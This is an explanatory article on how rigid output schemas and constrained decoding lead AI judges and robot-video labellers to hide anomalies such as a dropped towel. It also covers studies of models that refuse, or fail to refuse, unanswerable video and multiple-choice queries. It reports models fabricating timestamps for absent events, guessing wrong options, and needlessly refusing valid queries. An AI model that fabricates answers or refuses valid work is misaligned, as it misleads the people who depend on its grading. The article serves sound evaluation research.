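# How rigid output formats make AI judges misreport unusual episodes

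## What an AI judge is asked to fill in, and what the form rules out

Developers of AI systems and robots need to know how their systems behave over thousands of attempts at a task, far more than people have time to read or watch. AI judges, which are models that grade or label another system's behaviour or output, now do much of this checking. The practice is commonly called "LLM-as-a-judge" because large language models do most of it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the phrase for any model that assesses material against a rubric, a written set of grading criteria, and lists proposals to use such judges in scientific peer review, student grading, content moderation and hiring.

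The judge reads an episode, the full record of one attempt at a task. This may be a video for a robot, a conversation for a chatbot, or a log of every action and response for a software agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, calls this record a transcript or trajectory and distinguishes it from the outcome, the state of things after the attempt. For example, an agent can write that it booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation.

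Software can't easily count or compare thousands of free-form paragraphs, so developers give an AI judge an output schema, which specifies the fields it must fill in, their order and the values each may take. The answer is usually in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and values that software can parse. Consistent answers let developers compare one run of a test with the next. This matters most for what Anthropic calls regression tests, which a working system should pass nearly every time, because a falling score signals a problem only if "pass" means the same thing in every run.

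### Three rules

A prompt from robotics shows how much a schema can fix in advance. In *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 972 episodes of a two-armed robot folding towels. To compare with their own labelling method, they had Qwen3-VL, a model that takes video as input, divide episodes into eight named stages, from pulling one towel out of a pile to putting the folded towel in a box. The model could label about 3,000 samples in eight hours, compared with 100 for a person. The prompt they gave it contains all three rules that matter here.

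A closed label set is a list of permitted labels that the judge cannot add to. For example, the judge may be told, "Name each stage 'open the drawer', 'pick up the block' or 'close the drawer', and use no other name." Those three phrases are the only labels allowed for one of the tasks in *ActMem* (2026), a paper on memory in robots. If the robot drops the block behind the cabinet, none of them describes what happened.

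The full-coverage rule requires the judge to label every part of an episode, as in "Label every second from 00:00 to the end of the video." A closed set of labels on its own still lets the judge leave a strange stretch blank, which is at least a hint that something unusual happened, but full coverage rules out blanks. In the towel prompt, each stage must end when the next begins, and the judge must assign pauses or unclear small movements to whatever action is under way.

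The fixed-order rule requires labelled stages to appear in a set sequence, often exactly once each. For example, "flatten the towel" must appear once, after "place the towel" and before the first fold. *ARM* states the rule as "Each stage appears exactly once and in logical order." A judge that follows it must report a towel going into the box even if the robot never got that far, and it cannot report that a fold came undone and had to be repeated. The labels in *ActMem* are looser, since "open the drawer" may recur for every compartment the robot searches. Anthropic warns against a similar rule in tests of software agents, where graders check that the agent called its tools in a particular sequence. It found such checks "too rigid" because agents regularly reach the goal by valid routes that the test's designers had not foreseen.

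Together, the three rules allow only one sequence of labels for any towel video, because each of the eight stages must appear exactly once, in order and without gaps. The judge chooses only where the seven boundaries between stages fall.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in the software

Mao and colleagues state their rules in the prompt and parse the answer afterwards, so the model can break the rules. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) measured how often this happens by writing schemas into the prompts of nine OpenAI and Anthropic models and checking 3,997 answers against them. Under the main schema, the failure rate ranged from 3.5% for the most compliant model to 66.1% for the least compliant.

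Most of these failures were trivial, though. In 681 of the 1,126 failed answers, the model had wrapped its JSON in code-formatting marks. Only 8 failed mainly because they used a value from outside a permitted list. Models that often break rules on wrapping and length seem to keep to a list of labels very well, which is worrying if the list is wrong. The tasks were ordinary question answering, however, so the figure is weak evidence of what a judge does with a case the list's author never imagined.

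Even if a judge uses a label that isn't on the list, that label may not be recorded. In Verma's set-up, which follows common practice, the software returns a failed answer to the model with the error message and asks again, up to three more times. It would treat an off-list label chosen to report something odd the same way as a typo. The software in *ActMem* simply discards any stage name outside the vocabulary.

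Constrained decoding is software that prevents a language model from breaking the schema. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero and scales up the rest. If a field may hold only "success" or "failure", the model can follow the opening quotation mark only with a token that begins one of those two words. In tests on five small models, *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) found that between 78.6% and 92.9% of answers fitted the schema without this software and 100% with it.

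That guarantee covers only the form of the output. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) explains that prompting changes the probabilities of tokens while masking removes options, and that the result concerns what the software can emit, "not what the model prefers". OpenAI offers this guarantee to developers as Structured Outputs. Its guide promises that the model will not produce a value outside a permitted list, and it requires developers to make every field compulsory and forbid extra ones. Two kinds of answer can still depart from the schema: a safety refusal, which arrives in a separate field, and an answer cut off at the length limit. Neither is useful for reporting an unusual episode. The guide also warns that the model will always try to fit the schema, which "can result in hallucinations" when the input is unrelated to it, and suggests using the prompt to tell the model what to return in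 such cases.

### What happens to the barred answer

The idealised effect of a closed set is easy to write down. Let x be the episode together with the instructions, y a possible answer, and L the set of permitted answers. Barring everything outside L turns the judge's original probabilities into

$$p(y \mid x,\; y \in L) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in L} p(y' \mid x)}$$

Renormalisation scales up the probabilities of the permitted answers so that they sum to one, without changing their ratios to each other.

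Suppose a judge gives an episode a probability of 0.90 for "something else happened", 0.06 for "success" and 0.04 for "ordinary failure", but the form offers only the last two labels. Rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 gives "success" 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60 and "ordinary failure" 0.40. A second judge that gave the two labels 0.60 and 0.40 from the start would file an identical report, so a reader can't tell that the form removed 90% of the first judge's probability. Many pipelines keep only the top label, in which case the reader sees only "success".

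*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the total probability on permitted next tokens the "feasible mass", and notes that when this is far below one, the constraint substantially reshapes the model's distribution. If each label is a single token, the feasible mass in the example is 0.10. The software has to compute this number to rescale the probabilities, but the answer doesn't include it.

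Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026) measured some of this in *The Silent Vote*, calling the effect "Renormalization Bias". They studied two small models that sorted online comments by emotion or toxicity, and compared the usual method, which uses only the label tokens, with one that also credits each label with the probability of words close to it in meaning. For one model on the toxicity data, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.482 to 0.108. So restricting a model to its labels can make it look far more confident than it should. But the new method gives zero weight to any word that resembles none of the labels and again scales the remaining weights to sum to one, so "something else happened" would still be lost.

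Real constrained decoding only approximates the formula above, because it works token by token and cannot look ahead. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes three random binary digits and the rule permits only strings with exactly one 1 (001, 010 and 100). The formula gives each string a probability of 1/3. But both 0 and 1 are legal first digits, so the software leaves them at 1/2 each. Only 100 can follow from a first digit of 1, so that string gets 1/2, while 001 and 010 get 1/4 each. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through a five-digit case in which one string gets 1/2 instead of the formula's 1/17. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) notes that matching the formula exactly would require weighting each candidate token by the chance that the model goes on to finish a valid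 answer.

This can make a judge's report less accurate in an arbitrary way. If the three answers in the example are reworded as "The robot did something else" (0.90), "The robot succeeded" (0.06) and "Failure" (0.04), and again only the last two are permitted, the first word "The" is legal and has probability 0.96. Once the judge has written "The robot", the only legal continuation is "succeeded". The report gives success a probability of 0.96 instead of 0.60, only because the barred answer and the success label start with the same words. Özgü and colleagues built a correction that brings the output much closer to the formula. It would move the 0.96 back towards 0.60, but the report would still omit the 90% probability of "The robot did something else", because the formula leaves it out.

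### Anomalies and ambiguous items

An anomaly is an event or episode that none of the permitted labels describes, while an ambiguous item is one that several of them describe, so that careful people could defend different choices. Gur-Arieh and colleagues likewise distinguish cases that sit between categories from cases that "fall outside the schema altogether". Their best-known ambiguous case comes from an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to find library books depicting "sex acts", a question to which both yes and no are defensible answers for the Bible.

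An anomaly isn't always bad. Anthropic reports that in a flight-booking test, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for. The test scored this as a failure because "pass" was defined too narrowly and "fail" was the only other label. "Fail" was a forced label, meaning a permitted label that an anomaly receives because the schema accepts nothing else.

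Statisticians have long separated two reasons for a classifier to decline to answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), which surveys work on such classifiers going back to 1970, distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs where the classifier cannot reliably tell which answer is right, from novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike its training data. Novelty in this sense is similar to anomaly but not the same, because an unfamiliar episode may still fit a label well, and a familiar kind of accident may fit none.

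A common rule, set out in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), is to decline whenever the most probable label falls below some threshold. After renormalisation, this rule handles anomalies badly. The judge in the example reports 0.60 against 0.40, which looks like a close call between success and failure, so a person sent to settle it would look for the wrong thing. If the judge had instead given the two labels 0.095 and 0.005, with the same 0.90 on "something else happened", it would report "success" at 0.95 and pass most thresholds without review.

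### Where the observation gets lost

A strange event can drop out of the record at three points, and the cases differ in which one they expose.

The judge may not notice the anomaly. In *ActMem*, the labelling model receives one frame per second and at most twelve per episode. If a cup tips over and rights itself between two frames, the fall is missing from the model's input, and redesigning the form would not help.

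In other cases, the judge detects something unusual but has no field in which to report it. In the worked example, the judge had a probability to report, but the form did not allow it.

The judge may instead record the anomaly where nobody acts on it. The towel prompt in *ARM* requires a detailed timeline in prose, then JSON with the exact labels and no extra fields. The model can write in the timeline that the towel fell on the floor, but the software copies only stage names and times from the answer into the dataset. An anomaly recorded in a comment field can likewise have no effect if no gate uses that field. A gate is an automatic pass-or-fail decision based on a judge's output or other checks.

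The first two points can be hard to separate, because the wording of a form may affect what the judge sees. The towel prompt also tells the model that the video shows all the actions being carried out, and a model that accepts this may well mistake a botched fold for a successful one. One way to tell the two apart is to show the same judge the same episode again, keeping the assurance but adding a free-text field. If the judge mentions the towel on the floor in that field, it had seen the towel and left it out earlier because the form had no place for it. Losses of the third kind are the easiest to find, provided someone kept the raw answers and reads them.

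## Robot episodes: a video grader that must find every step in order

Developers usually label the stages in robot videos to train a reward model, which scores a robot's progress on its task at each moment. They then use those scores to choose which parts of the recordings another model learns to imitate. If a mistake doesn't show up in the labels, the robot may learn to repeat it.

### A dropped towel

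*ARM* prints its towel-folding prompt in full. Mao and colleagues ran it in LeRobot, an open-source robotics toolkit from the company Hugging Face. In slightly shortened form, the eight permitted labels are:

1. Extracting exactly one towel from a cluttered pile
2. Placing it in the middle of the table
3. Flattening it
4. Folding it from bottom to top
5. Folding it from top to bottom
6. Folding the right side to the centre
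7. Folding the left side over to make a compact rectangle
8. Carrying the folded towel to a storage box and putting it fully inside

These labels describe steps that went well. "Exactly one towel" and "fully inside" are also among the paper's conditions for a successful attempt. If the robot pulls out two towels stuck together, the only label available for those seconds is the one for pulling out exactly one. Because all eight labels must appear, every valid answer describes a successful attempt.

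The prompt also defines a stage as beginning at the first frame in which the robot clearly starts the action and ending when the action is visibly complete and the towel has settled. Another rule is not to cut the video into equal pieces, presumably because a model that can't find the boundaries will space them evenly.

The prompt states that the video shows all the actions, but nothing in the procedure checks this, and video models asked for the time of an event often give one even when the event never happened. The statement is especially doubtful for the 163 of 972 episodes that are error corrections, which are meant to teach the robot how to recover. *ARM* describes such data as fragmented, and a fragment that begins halfway through the folding can't show all eight stages. If Mao and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL these videos too, the prompt required it to find stages that weren't there.

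Suppose that a video lasts 90 seconds, a little longer than the dataset's average of about 74. The robot finishes the last fold at 1:10 and lifts the towel. At 1:18 it drops the towel beside the box, at 1:24 it has picked the towel up again, and at 1:30 the towel is in the box. The prompt requires times in whole seconds, so the seven boundaries between stages must fall on seven different seconds out of the 89 between the start and the end of the video. The number of ways to choose them is

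$$\binom{89}{7} = 6{,}890{,}268{,}572$$

The judge can choose from almost seven billion valid answers, but none of them shows that the robot dropped the towel. The most accurate one labels everything from 1:10 to 1:30 as carrying the towel to the box and putting it inside. A robot that carried the towel slowly for 20 seconds without dropping it would get the same answer. Even if the judge mentioned the drop in its prose timeline, the dataset would not include it.

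The problem is worse if the fall undoes the folds and the robot has to make them again. Each folding label may appear only once, so to give a valid answer the judge must wrongly count either the second round of folding as "carrying" or the first round as "flattening".

### What human annotators could do instead

People who label robot videos by stage can be given more options. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on videos of a robot folding T-shirts while a person controlled its arms. Human annotators recorded the first and last frame of every stage. They also marked the start and end of any serious mistake, such as an arm hitting the table hard or a whole sequence of motions done in reverse. They discarded any recording that was missing a stage. Chen and colleagues then excluded recordings with serious mistakes from the reward model's training.

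After this filtering, every remaining video showed all the stages. ARM's prompt includes the same claim about its videos, but without the filtering needed to make it true. Mao and colleagues had a good reason to keep slow and imperfect episodes, because a robot can hardly learn to recover from mistakes if nothing goes wrong in the recordings. But the eight labels describe those episodes worst.

The human protocol also has a drawback. The annotators noticed mistakes and had a way to report them, but the reward model trained only on videos without mistakes, and it later had to recognise failure on a robot that fails often.

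### Progress that cannot fall

To train a reward model, developers have to turn stage labels into a number for each frame. Elapsed time is a poor choice, because demonstrations differ in speed. Chen and colleagues point out that a fully flattened shirt could get any value from 0.2 to 0.8 depending on how long the person took. They use this formula instead:

$$y_t = P_{k-1} + \bar{\alpha}_k \,\frac{t - s_k}{e_k - s_k}$$

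Here t is a frame in stage k, which runs from s_k to e_k. The term ᾱ_k is stage k's average share of an episode across the dataset, and P_{k−1} is the sum of those averages for all earlier stages. A shirt that has just been flattened gets the same progress value in every video. Within a stage, progress rises linearly.

LeRobot's documentation for its version of SARM applies the same formula after users have annotated the stages. In the dropped-towel video, suppose the last stage takes 10% of an average episode, the share Chen and colleagues measured for putting a folded T-shirt in its corner. Progress is then 0.90 at 1:10, when the stage begins. At 1:18, when the robot drops the towel, it is 0.90 + 0.10 × 8/20 = 0.94. At 1:24, when the robot has picked it up again, progress is 0.90 + 0.10 × 14/20 = 0.97. Progress rises by three points while the towel lies beside the box. The formula always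 raises progress within a stage, because the slope is the stage's average share divided by its length in the video, and both are positive.

Chen and colleagues use these numbers to train a policy, the model that controls the robot, by behaviour cloning, in which the policy learns to imitate recorded actions. In their version, reward-aligned behaviour cloning, they weight each short chunk of a recording by the progress made during it. A chunk gets zero weight if progress falls, full weight if it rises by more than 0.01, and partial weight in between.

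With their settings of 25 actions per chunk and 30 frames per second, each chunk of the last stage would gain about 0.004, whether the robot was carrying the towel or dropping it. A clean 14-second carry would have gained about 0.006 per chunk. The lost time does lower the gain, but the formula spreads that penalty evenly over the stage, so the policy learns from the drop as much as from the careful carrying before it. If progress had fallen at 1:18, the weighting would have removed the drop from training.

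This assumes a reward model that reproduces its labels exactly. A real one learns from many videos and might recognise a drop anyway.

### A test on runs that went wrong

Chen and colleagues tested this with 36 runs in which a robot tried to fold T-shirts autonomously: 12 successes, 12 partial successes and 12 failures. Each reward model scored progress throughout the run, and a fixed rule turned the scores into a verdict. A run counted as a success if its final progress was above 0.8 and its average over the last third was above 0.6. The rule divided the rest into partial successes and failures by average progress.

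| Reward model | Successes right (of 12) | Partial successes right (of 12) | Failures right (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLC | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| GVL | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| REDS | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| ReWiND | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| SARM without rewound video | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| SARM | 12 | 11 | 12 |

VLC is a vision-language model, meaning it takes both images and text. Its developers trained it to put video frames in order, which encourages scores that keep rising. It judged all the successful runs correctly but none of the others, and Chen and colleagues call it "excessively optimistic". On a second task, unloading dishes from a rack, VLC again scored 12, 0 and 0.

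VLC's output had no fixed-order rule, so this result doesn't prove what such a rule does. VLC could have given a low score at any time, but its training seems to have taught it not to. The other rows make it harder still to draw a general lesson. REDS's training also favours rising scores, yet REDS judged 15 of the 24 unsuccessful runs correctly. GVL receives its frames in shuffled order, so it can't use their position as a sign of progress, yet it recognised none of the successful runs.

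The two SARM rows are a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the use of rewound video during training. Chen and colleagues added up to four earlier frames in reverse order to the end of a clip, so that the shirt seemed to come unfolded. Human demonstrations contain few real setbacks, and the rewound clips gave the model examples of lost progress. Without them, the number of correct verdicts fell from 35 to 30, and all the additional errors were on partial successes and failures.

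On videos of people's demonstrations, the version without rewound video did slightly better, with a mean squared error of 0.008 against 0.009. A developer who tested only on clean demonstrations would have seen no reason to use rewound video. For dishes, using rewound video raised the number of correct verdicts from 27 to 30, though the model also misjudged two successes that it had judged correctly without it. The differences are only a few runs in each category, so each is weak evidence, but they are in the same direction for both tasks.

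Misjudged progress also hurt the robot's performance. ReWiND, which introduced the rewinding trick, bases its training labels on elapsed time. When Chen and colleagues trained a policy with ReWiND's scores instead of SARM's, the robot folded a flattened shirt in 6 of 12 attempts, down from 10, and a crumpled one in 3, down from 8.

One failed run is much like the towel problem. The robot had nearly finished folding the shirt when it suddenly crumpled it, then put it in the corner. ReWiND gave the final state a high score. SARM's score followed events more closely, but a judge restricted to SARM's stage names would have had to label the final seconds "Put folded T-shirt into corner".

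### Three labels that can come in any order

Mao and colleagues replace the stages with three labels for short intervals of video. "Progressing" means the robot moves closer to its goal, "regressing" means it moves away from the goal, makes an error or fails, and "stagnant" means it waits or achieves nothing substantial. People label some videos, and a reward model trained on these videos labels the rest. Using the three labels is two and a half times as fast for people as marking stages.

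The judge must still give every interval a label from a closed set, but the labels no longer have to follow a fixed order. In the dropped-towel video, it can report progress until 1:18, then regression, then progress again. It also estimates separately whether the robot has completed the task, instead of inferring success from the labels alone. In a test on 12 successful and 12 failed episodes, Mao and colleagues' model classified all 24 correctly, while SARM classified 10 of the successes and 11 of the failures correctly.

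Their policy results look like strong support for the new labels:

| Training method | Success at folding towels | What changed from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour cloning | 62.1% | |
| SARM's stage-based progress with its weighting | 78.5% | Progress scores now weight the recordings |
| ARM's three labels with SARM's weighting | 92.3% | New labels and a new reward model |
| ARM's three labels with ARM's weighting | 99.4% | Weights now adjust for the length of the episode |

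The relevant step is the one from 78.5% to 92.3%, which Mao and colleagues credit to the labels. But the reward model also changed in that step. ARM's model predicts several intervals at once and estimates completion separately, and either difference might account for some of the gain. The last step doesn't involve labels.

None of these figures measures the harm done by the prompt. Qwen3-VL's labels appear only in a plot of progress curves, where they form a stepped line instead of a smooth one. Stage labels from human experts also form a stepped line, which suggests that the stage format causes the steps, not the model's visual ability. The plot provides no evidence about mishaps.

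Neither *ARM* nor *SARM* tests the effect of each rule in the prompt by running it on videos with known accidents, removing one rule at a time, and counting how many accidents the judge reports. Even without that test, the rules themselves show that a valid answer cannot report the drop. How often this causes errors in a dataset depends on how many of its episodes contain drops. Drops may be rare in the 809 of 972 episodes that are expert demonstrations.

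The three labels also lose information. *ARM* shows an episode in which the robot adjusts the edge of the towel before the final fold. The adjustment is necessary, but it briefly moves the towel further from its final shape, so the model labels it "regressing" and estimated progress falls from 86.15% to 84.62%. Mao and colleagues present this as a success, which it is as a measure of progress.

Someone looking for accidents, though, can't tell from this label whether the robot straightened an edge, dropped the towel or knocked over the box. The software adds up the labels to build the progress curve, so an interval of edge-straightening lowers the curve as much as one in which the towel falls. A dangerous event may not get the label at all. If an arm strikes the table while the fold advances, the annotator has to choose between progress and error. SARM's human annotators had a separate mark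 for a heavy blow to the table.

ARM's weighting can make this worse because it gives zero weight to any chunk without a net gain in progress. A policy may therefore learn nothing from a necessary adjustment, just as it learns nothing from a drop.

### Similar prompts in 2026

Much of the appeal of automatic labelling is its lower cost. Chen (2026) introduces a stage-based reward model for many tasks and notes that earlier stage-based models are accurate but need new annotations for every task. Several robot models from 2026 get such annotations from a vision-language model, using different combinations of the three rules.

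*AtomVLA* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to divide videos of tabletop tasks into steps. The prompt supplies a "standardized vocabulary" of patterns such as "Pick up [object]" and "Push [object]", and requires the steps to cover every frame. Steps may repeat and come in any order, so the judge could report that the robot picked up a mug twice, which would at least hint that the robot had dropped it. But the prompt also states the task's goal and asks for steps "that achieve this goal", which again presumes that the robot succeeded.

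In AtomVLA, a labelling error can directly affect what the robot aims for. Sun and colleagues use the first frame after each step as the goal image, and reward actions predicted to bring the robot closer to it. If the judge ends "Place mug on plate" just after the mug has fallen over, actions predicted to lead to a fallen mug are rewarded. The resulting policy succeeded in 97.0% of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, so such errors can't have been very harmful there. However, LIBERO's videos are expert demonstrations, and a prompt that assumes success does little damage when the robot nearly always succeeds.

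The lists can also limit how high a judge can count. For a robot pulling tissues from a box, *ActMem* has labels for the first, second and third pull, but not for a fourth. The researchers checked a sample of the labels by hand, which could catch a miscount if the sample included one.

Even a very large labeling project can include an escape option. In *From Foundation to Application*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.6-27B to label about 60,000 hours of data from a closed list of 18 labels. Fifteen are actions such as "fold" and "pour", and the other three are "transit" for moving an empty gripper, "idle" for keeping still, and "other" for an action not on the list. The model also writes a short instruction for each step in its own words.

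Even so, the judge would probably leave out the dropped towel. "Other" is for actions missing from the list, and carrying a towel is listed as "move". Wu and colleagues have the judge group grasping, carrying and releasing an object into one step. A new step begins only when the object or the type of action changes, or when a long pause marks a new sub-goal. A robot that drops a towel and promptly picks it up again is still moving the same towel. An "other" label helps only if the rules for dividing the video make the unusual event a separate step.

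*PDRVLA* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) drops the list and lets a model describe each step freely, but it still labels every frame, 1.79 billion in all. The model looks at about one frame per second, 4.4% of the total, and software copies each label to the frames in between. Any frames after the last boundary get the label "done". If the model puts that boundary where a robot sets down a cup, and the cup then rolls off the table, the fall is labelled "done".

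Full coverage is also common when people do the labelling. In *METIS* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), human annotators divide each video into consecutive steps without gaps, describe each step in their own words and finish with a label such as "End" to mark completion. Labelling without gaps makes sense for training, because models need a label for what the robot is doing at every moment. It becomes a problem when someone uses the same labels to find out what went wrong.

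### Describing the video before dividing it

LeRobot now has a labelling tool that avoids some of these problems. Hugging Face's *Extensive Language Support in LeRobot Dataset* (2026) presents it as a way to prepare data for robots that can change plans and answer questions during a task. According to the tool's documentation, Hugging Face's *Annotation Pipeline*, the model first describes only what it sees, without guessing at the task. It then receives this description and divides the episode into steps, which it names freely.

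This removes the closed list, the fixed order and the assurance that every stage is present. The boundary instructions should also help, because under them a new event begins whenever the robot grasps or releases an object. In the towel video, that would put boundaries at the drop and at the second grasp, and the model could name the step between them "retrieve the fallen towel".

The dataset could still leave out the drop. After the model has divided the video, the software closes any gaps so that every frame belongs to exactly one step. The documentation doesn't list the initial description among the output annotations, so a mishap reaches the dataset only if it is recorded as a step or in one of the tool's other annotations. The tool checks its output for things such as timestamps and valid JSON before saving it, but an answer that omits the drop passes all of these checks.

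The tool also allows at most eight steps per episode by default. Folding a towel without a mishap takes eight steps in ARM's scheme. If the model divided the task the same way, it would have no step left for the drop unless it merged two others or the user raised the limit.

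## Questions with no valid answer: video search and multiple choice

Nobody can tell how many forced labels a robot dataset contains without first counting its accidents. Researchers in two related fields avoid this problem by writing questions they know have no valid answer. They ask a model to find an event that never happens in a video, or remove the correct option from a multiple-choice question, and then count how often the model answers anyway.

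### Searching a video for an event that isn't there

In video temporal grounding, a model receives a video and a short description of an event, and must return the event's start and end times. In the standard datasets, every query has an answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning to Refuse* that most models built on the assumption that an answer always exists return a segment even if the event is unrelated to the video.

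Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Evidence*, ran an extreme version of this test by turning every frame black. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, still gave a time for 12% of queries. After ordinary fine-tuning on 2,400 correct answers, that rose to 78%. Time-R1, a public model made from Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning, gave a time for 80%. The usual benchmark also rewards guessing, since always answering "the first ten seconds" is two thirds as accurate as the original Qwen model.

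A black video and a query borrowed from an unrelated video are both easy cases. Lee and colleagues wanted queries that are almost right, so they had GPT-5-mini change one, two or three elements of a true description. They used 11 kinds of change, such as a different object, colour, number or place. One kind reverses two actions. If a woman turns on the TV and then sits on the sofa, the reversed query has her sitting down first. Every object and action in that query appears in the video, so it is wrong only about the order.

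Queries with fewer changes are harder to reject. Time-R1's F1 score, which penalises both missed and needless refusals, was 86.3 out of 100 for queries with three changes, 77.5 for two and 60.0 for one.

### Three ways to let a model refuse

Lee and colleagues compared three remedies. RaTSG and NA-VMR have a separate component that classifies each query as relevant or irrelevant. Lee and colleagues instead instructed the larger vision-language models to refuse irrelevant queries and explain why. They then trained three of these models further with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each query and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

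The most convincing comparison uses 100 valid queries and 100 near misses that people wrote by hand. Lee and colleagues published F1 scores for it, and the counts can be worked out from those. If a model refuses R of the near misses and W of the valid queries, its F1 score for refusals is

$$F = \frac{2R}{R + W + 100}$$

The score for accepted queries has the same form, so the two scores together determine R and W.

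| Model | Remedy | Near misses refused (of 100) | Valid queries refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaTSG | Classifier | about 38 | about 33 |
| NA-VMR | Classifier | 52 | 47 |
| TimeChat | Instruction | 0 | 0 |
| Time-R1 | Instruction | 38 | 20 |
| Time-R1 | Instruction and refusal training | 62 | 19 |
| VideoChat-R1 | Instruction | 29 | 17 |
| VideoChat-R1 | Instruction and refusal training | 56 | 21 |
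| VideoChat-R1-thinking | Instruction | 35 | 19 |
| VideoChat-R1-thinking | Instruction and refusal training | 52 | 23 |

The classifiers did little better than chance on near misses. Their developers had trained them on queries shuffled between videos, which the classifiers reject well. RaTSG's F1 score for refusals was 83.9 on shuffled queries from one dataset but 36.5 on near misses made from the same dataset.

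The effect of the instruction depended on the model. TimeChat never refused, even though its prompt included the instruction to refuse irrelevant queries. The three models trained with reinforcement learning refused about a third of the near misses, but also about a fifth of the valid queries.

Refusal training raised the first number a lot and barely changed the second. Its central reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} \text{IoU} & \text{if the event occurs and the model gives a segment} \\ 1 & \text{if the event does not occur and the model gives no segment} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

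IoU, or intersection over union, is the time that two segments share divided by the total time they cover. If the event lasts from 0:10 to 0:20 and the model answers 0:15 to 0:25, the IoU is 5/15, or about 0.33.

This reward favors refusing. Suppose a model gives the event a probability p of being in the video and expects an IoU of 0.41 if it is, which is Time-R1's average on valid queries. The average reward is then 0.41p for answering and 1 − p for refusing. On this reward alone, the model should refuse whenever p is below 1/1.41, or 0.71, even if the event is more likely than not to be there. Three quarters of the training queries were also near misses. Surprisingly, needless refusals rose by only four in a hundred for the two VideoChat models and fell by one in a hundred for Time-R1. On the original benchmark, where every query is valid, average IoU went from 41.2% to 41.3% for Time-R1,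 from 36.4% to 35.5% for VideoChat-R1 and from 34.9% to 35.4% for its thinking version.

The choice of training examples mattered more than the reward. When Lee and colleagues used the same reward with only shuffled queries, Time-R1's score on one-change near misses fell from 60.0 to 55.6. With near misses in the training data, it rose to 68.0, and extra rewards for explaining the mismatch and correcting the query raised it to 70.6. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the near-miss data lowered a combined score for refusals and timing from 45.9 to 20.9.

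### Multiple choice without the right option

Góral and Wiśnios showed in 2024 that language models often pick an option even when every option is wrong. In *Instruction Boundary*, Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025) used 450 multiple-choice questions, of which a third had one correct option, a third had several and a third had none, a mix that might occur in a flawed dataset. They used a full prompt with an instruction to write "No correct answer" where that applied, and a short prompt with an instruction to give "only the option number(s)".

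With the full prompt, GPT-4o recognised 28.7% of the questions without a correct option, and the other four models recognised between 4.7% and 18.2%. With the short prompt, GPT-4o recognised 4.7% and the others at most 4.0%. The short prompt also dropped some advice on weighing the evidence, so the missing permission may not explain the whole difference. The absolute numbers are also doubtful, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 12.7% of the ordinary single-answer questions correctly with the full prompt and 88.7% with the short one, which suggests a problem with the prompt or the scoring.

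Newer models do much better, at least in mathematics. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, took ten-option questions, removed the correct option and let the model choose one of the other nine or write "ABSTAIN". They discarded questions where another option was also right, such as one where 1:04 and 15:60 expressed the same ratio, which left 1,118. To separate ignorance from a failure to refuse, they looked at the questions each model had answered correctly in all three attempts when the right option was present.

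Every prompt explained that a correct answer earned 4 points, a wrong one lost 1, and abstaining scored 0. The prompts differed in what they said about when to abstain. The table shows the share of questions on which the model still chose a wrong option.

| Model | Told only to maximise its score | Told to abstain if unsure | Told to abstain if no choice is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
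| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

With the third instruction, GPT-5 chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4%. Inviting the models to abstain when unsure worked much less well, probably because a model can be confident in an answer that isn't on the list. An escape option for anomalies should therefore cover cases where the labels may not fit, not only cases where the model is unsure.

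Changing the penalty to half a point or two points made almost no difference. GPT-5-mini's rate stayed between 12.8% and 13.2%. This is only weak evidence that penalties don't work, because all of them were small compared with the 4 points for a correct answer. A guess is worth making with a penalty of 1 if it has more than a 20% chance of being right, and with a penalty of 2 the threshold is only 33%.

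Models may also do better on mathematics than on other subjects because they can check their answer against each option. In a test of 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option for 42.2% of those it could otherwise answer. That test had fewer options per question, so this rate isn't directly comparable to the mathematics rate.

Models are less likely to choose "none of the above" when the wrong options resemble a right one. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested models that assign probabilities to a list of choices, with every correct choice removed and "none of the above" added. The models selected it for 93% to 100% of lists made of random choices, 79% to 88% of lists of plausible wrong answers from HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and only 7% to 37% of lists from ECtHR, a dataset of human rights cases. A grading form's labels are usually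 plausible for the task, so a test with random labels would make an escape option look more reliable than it is.

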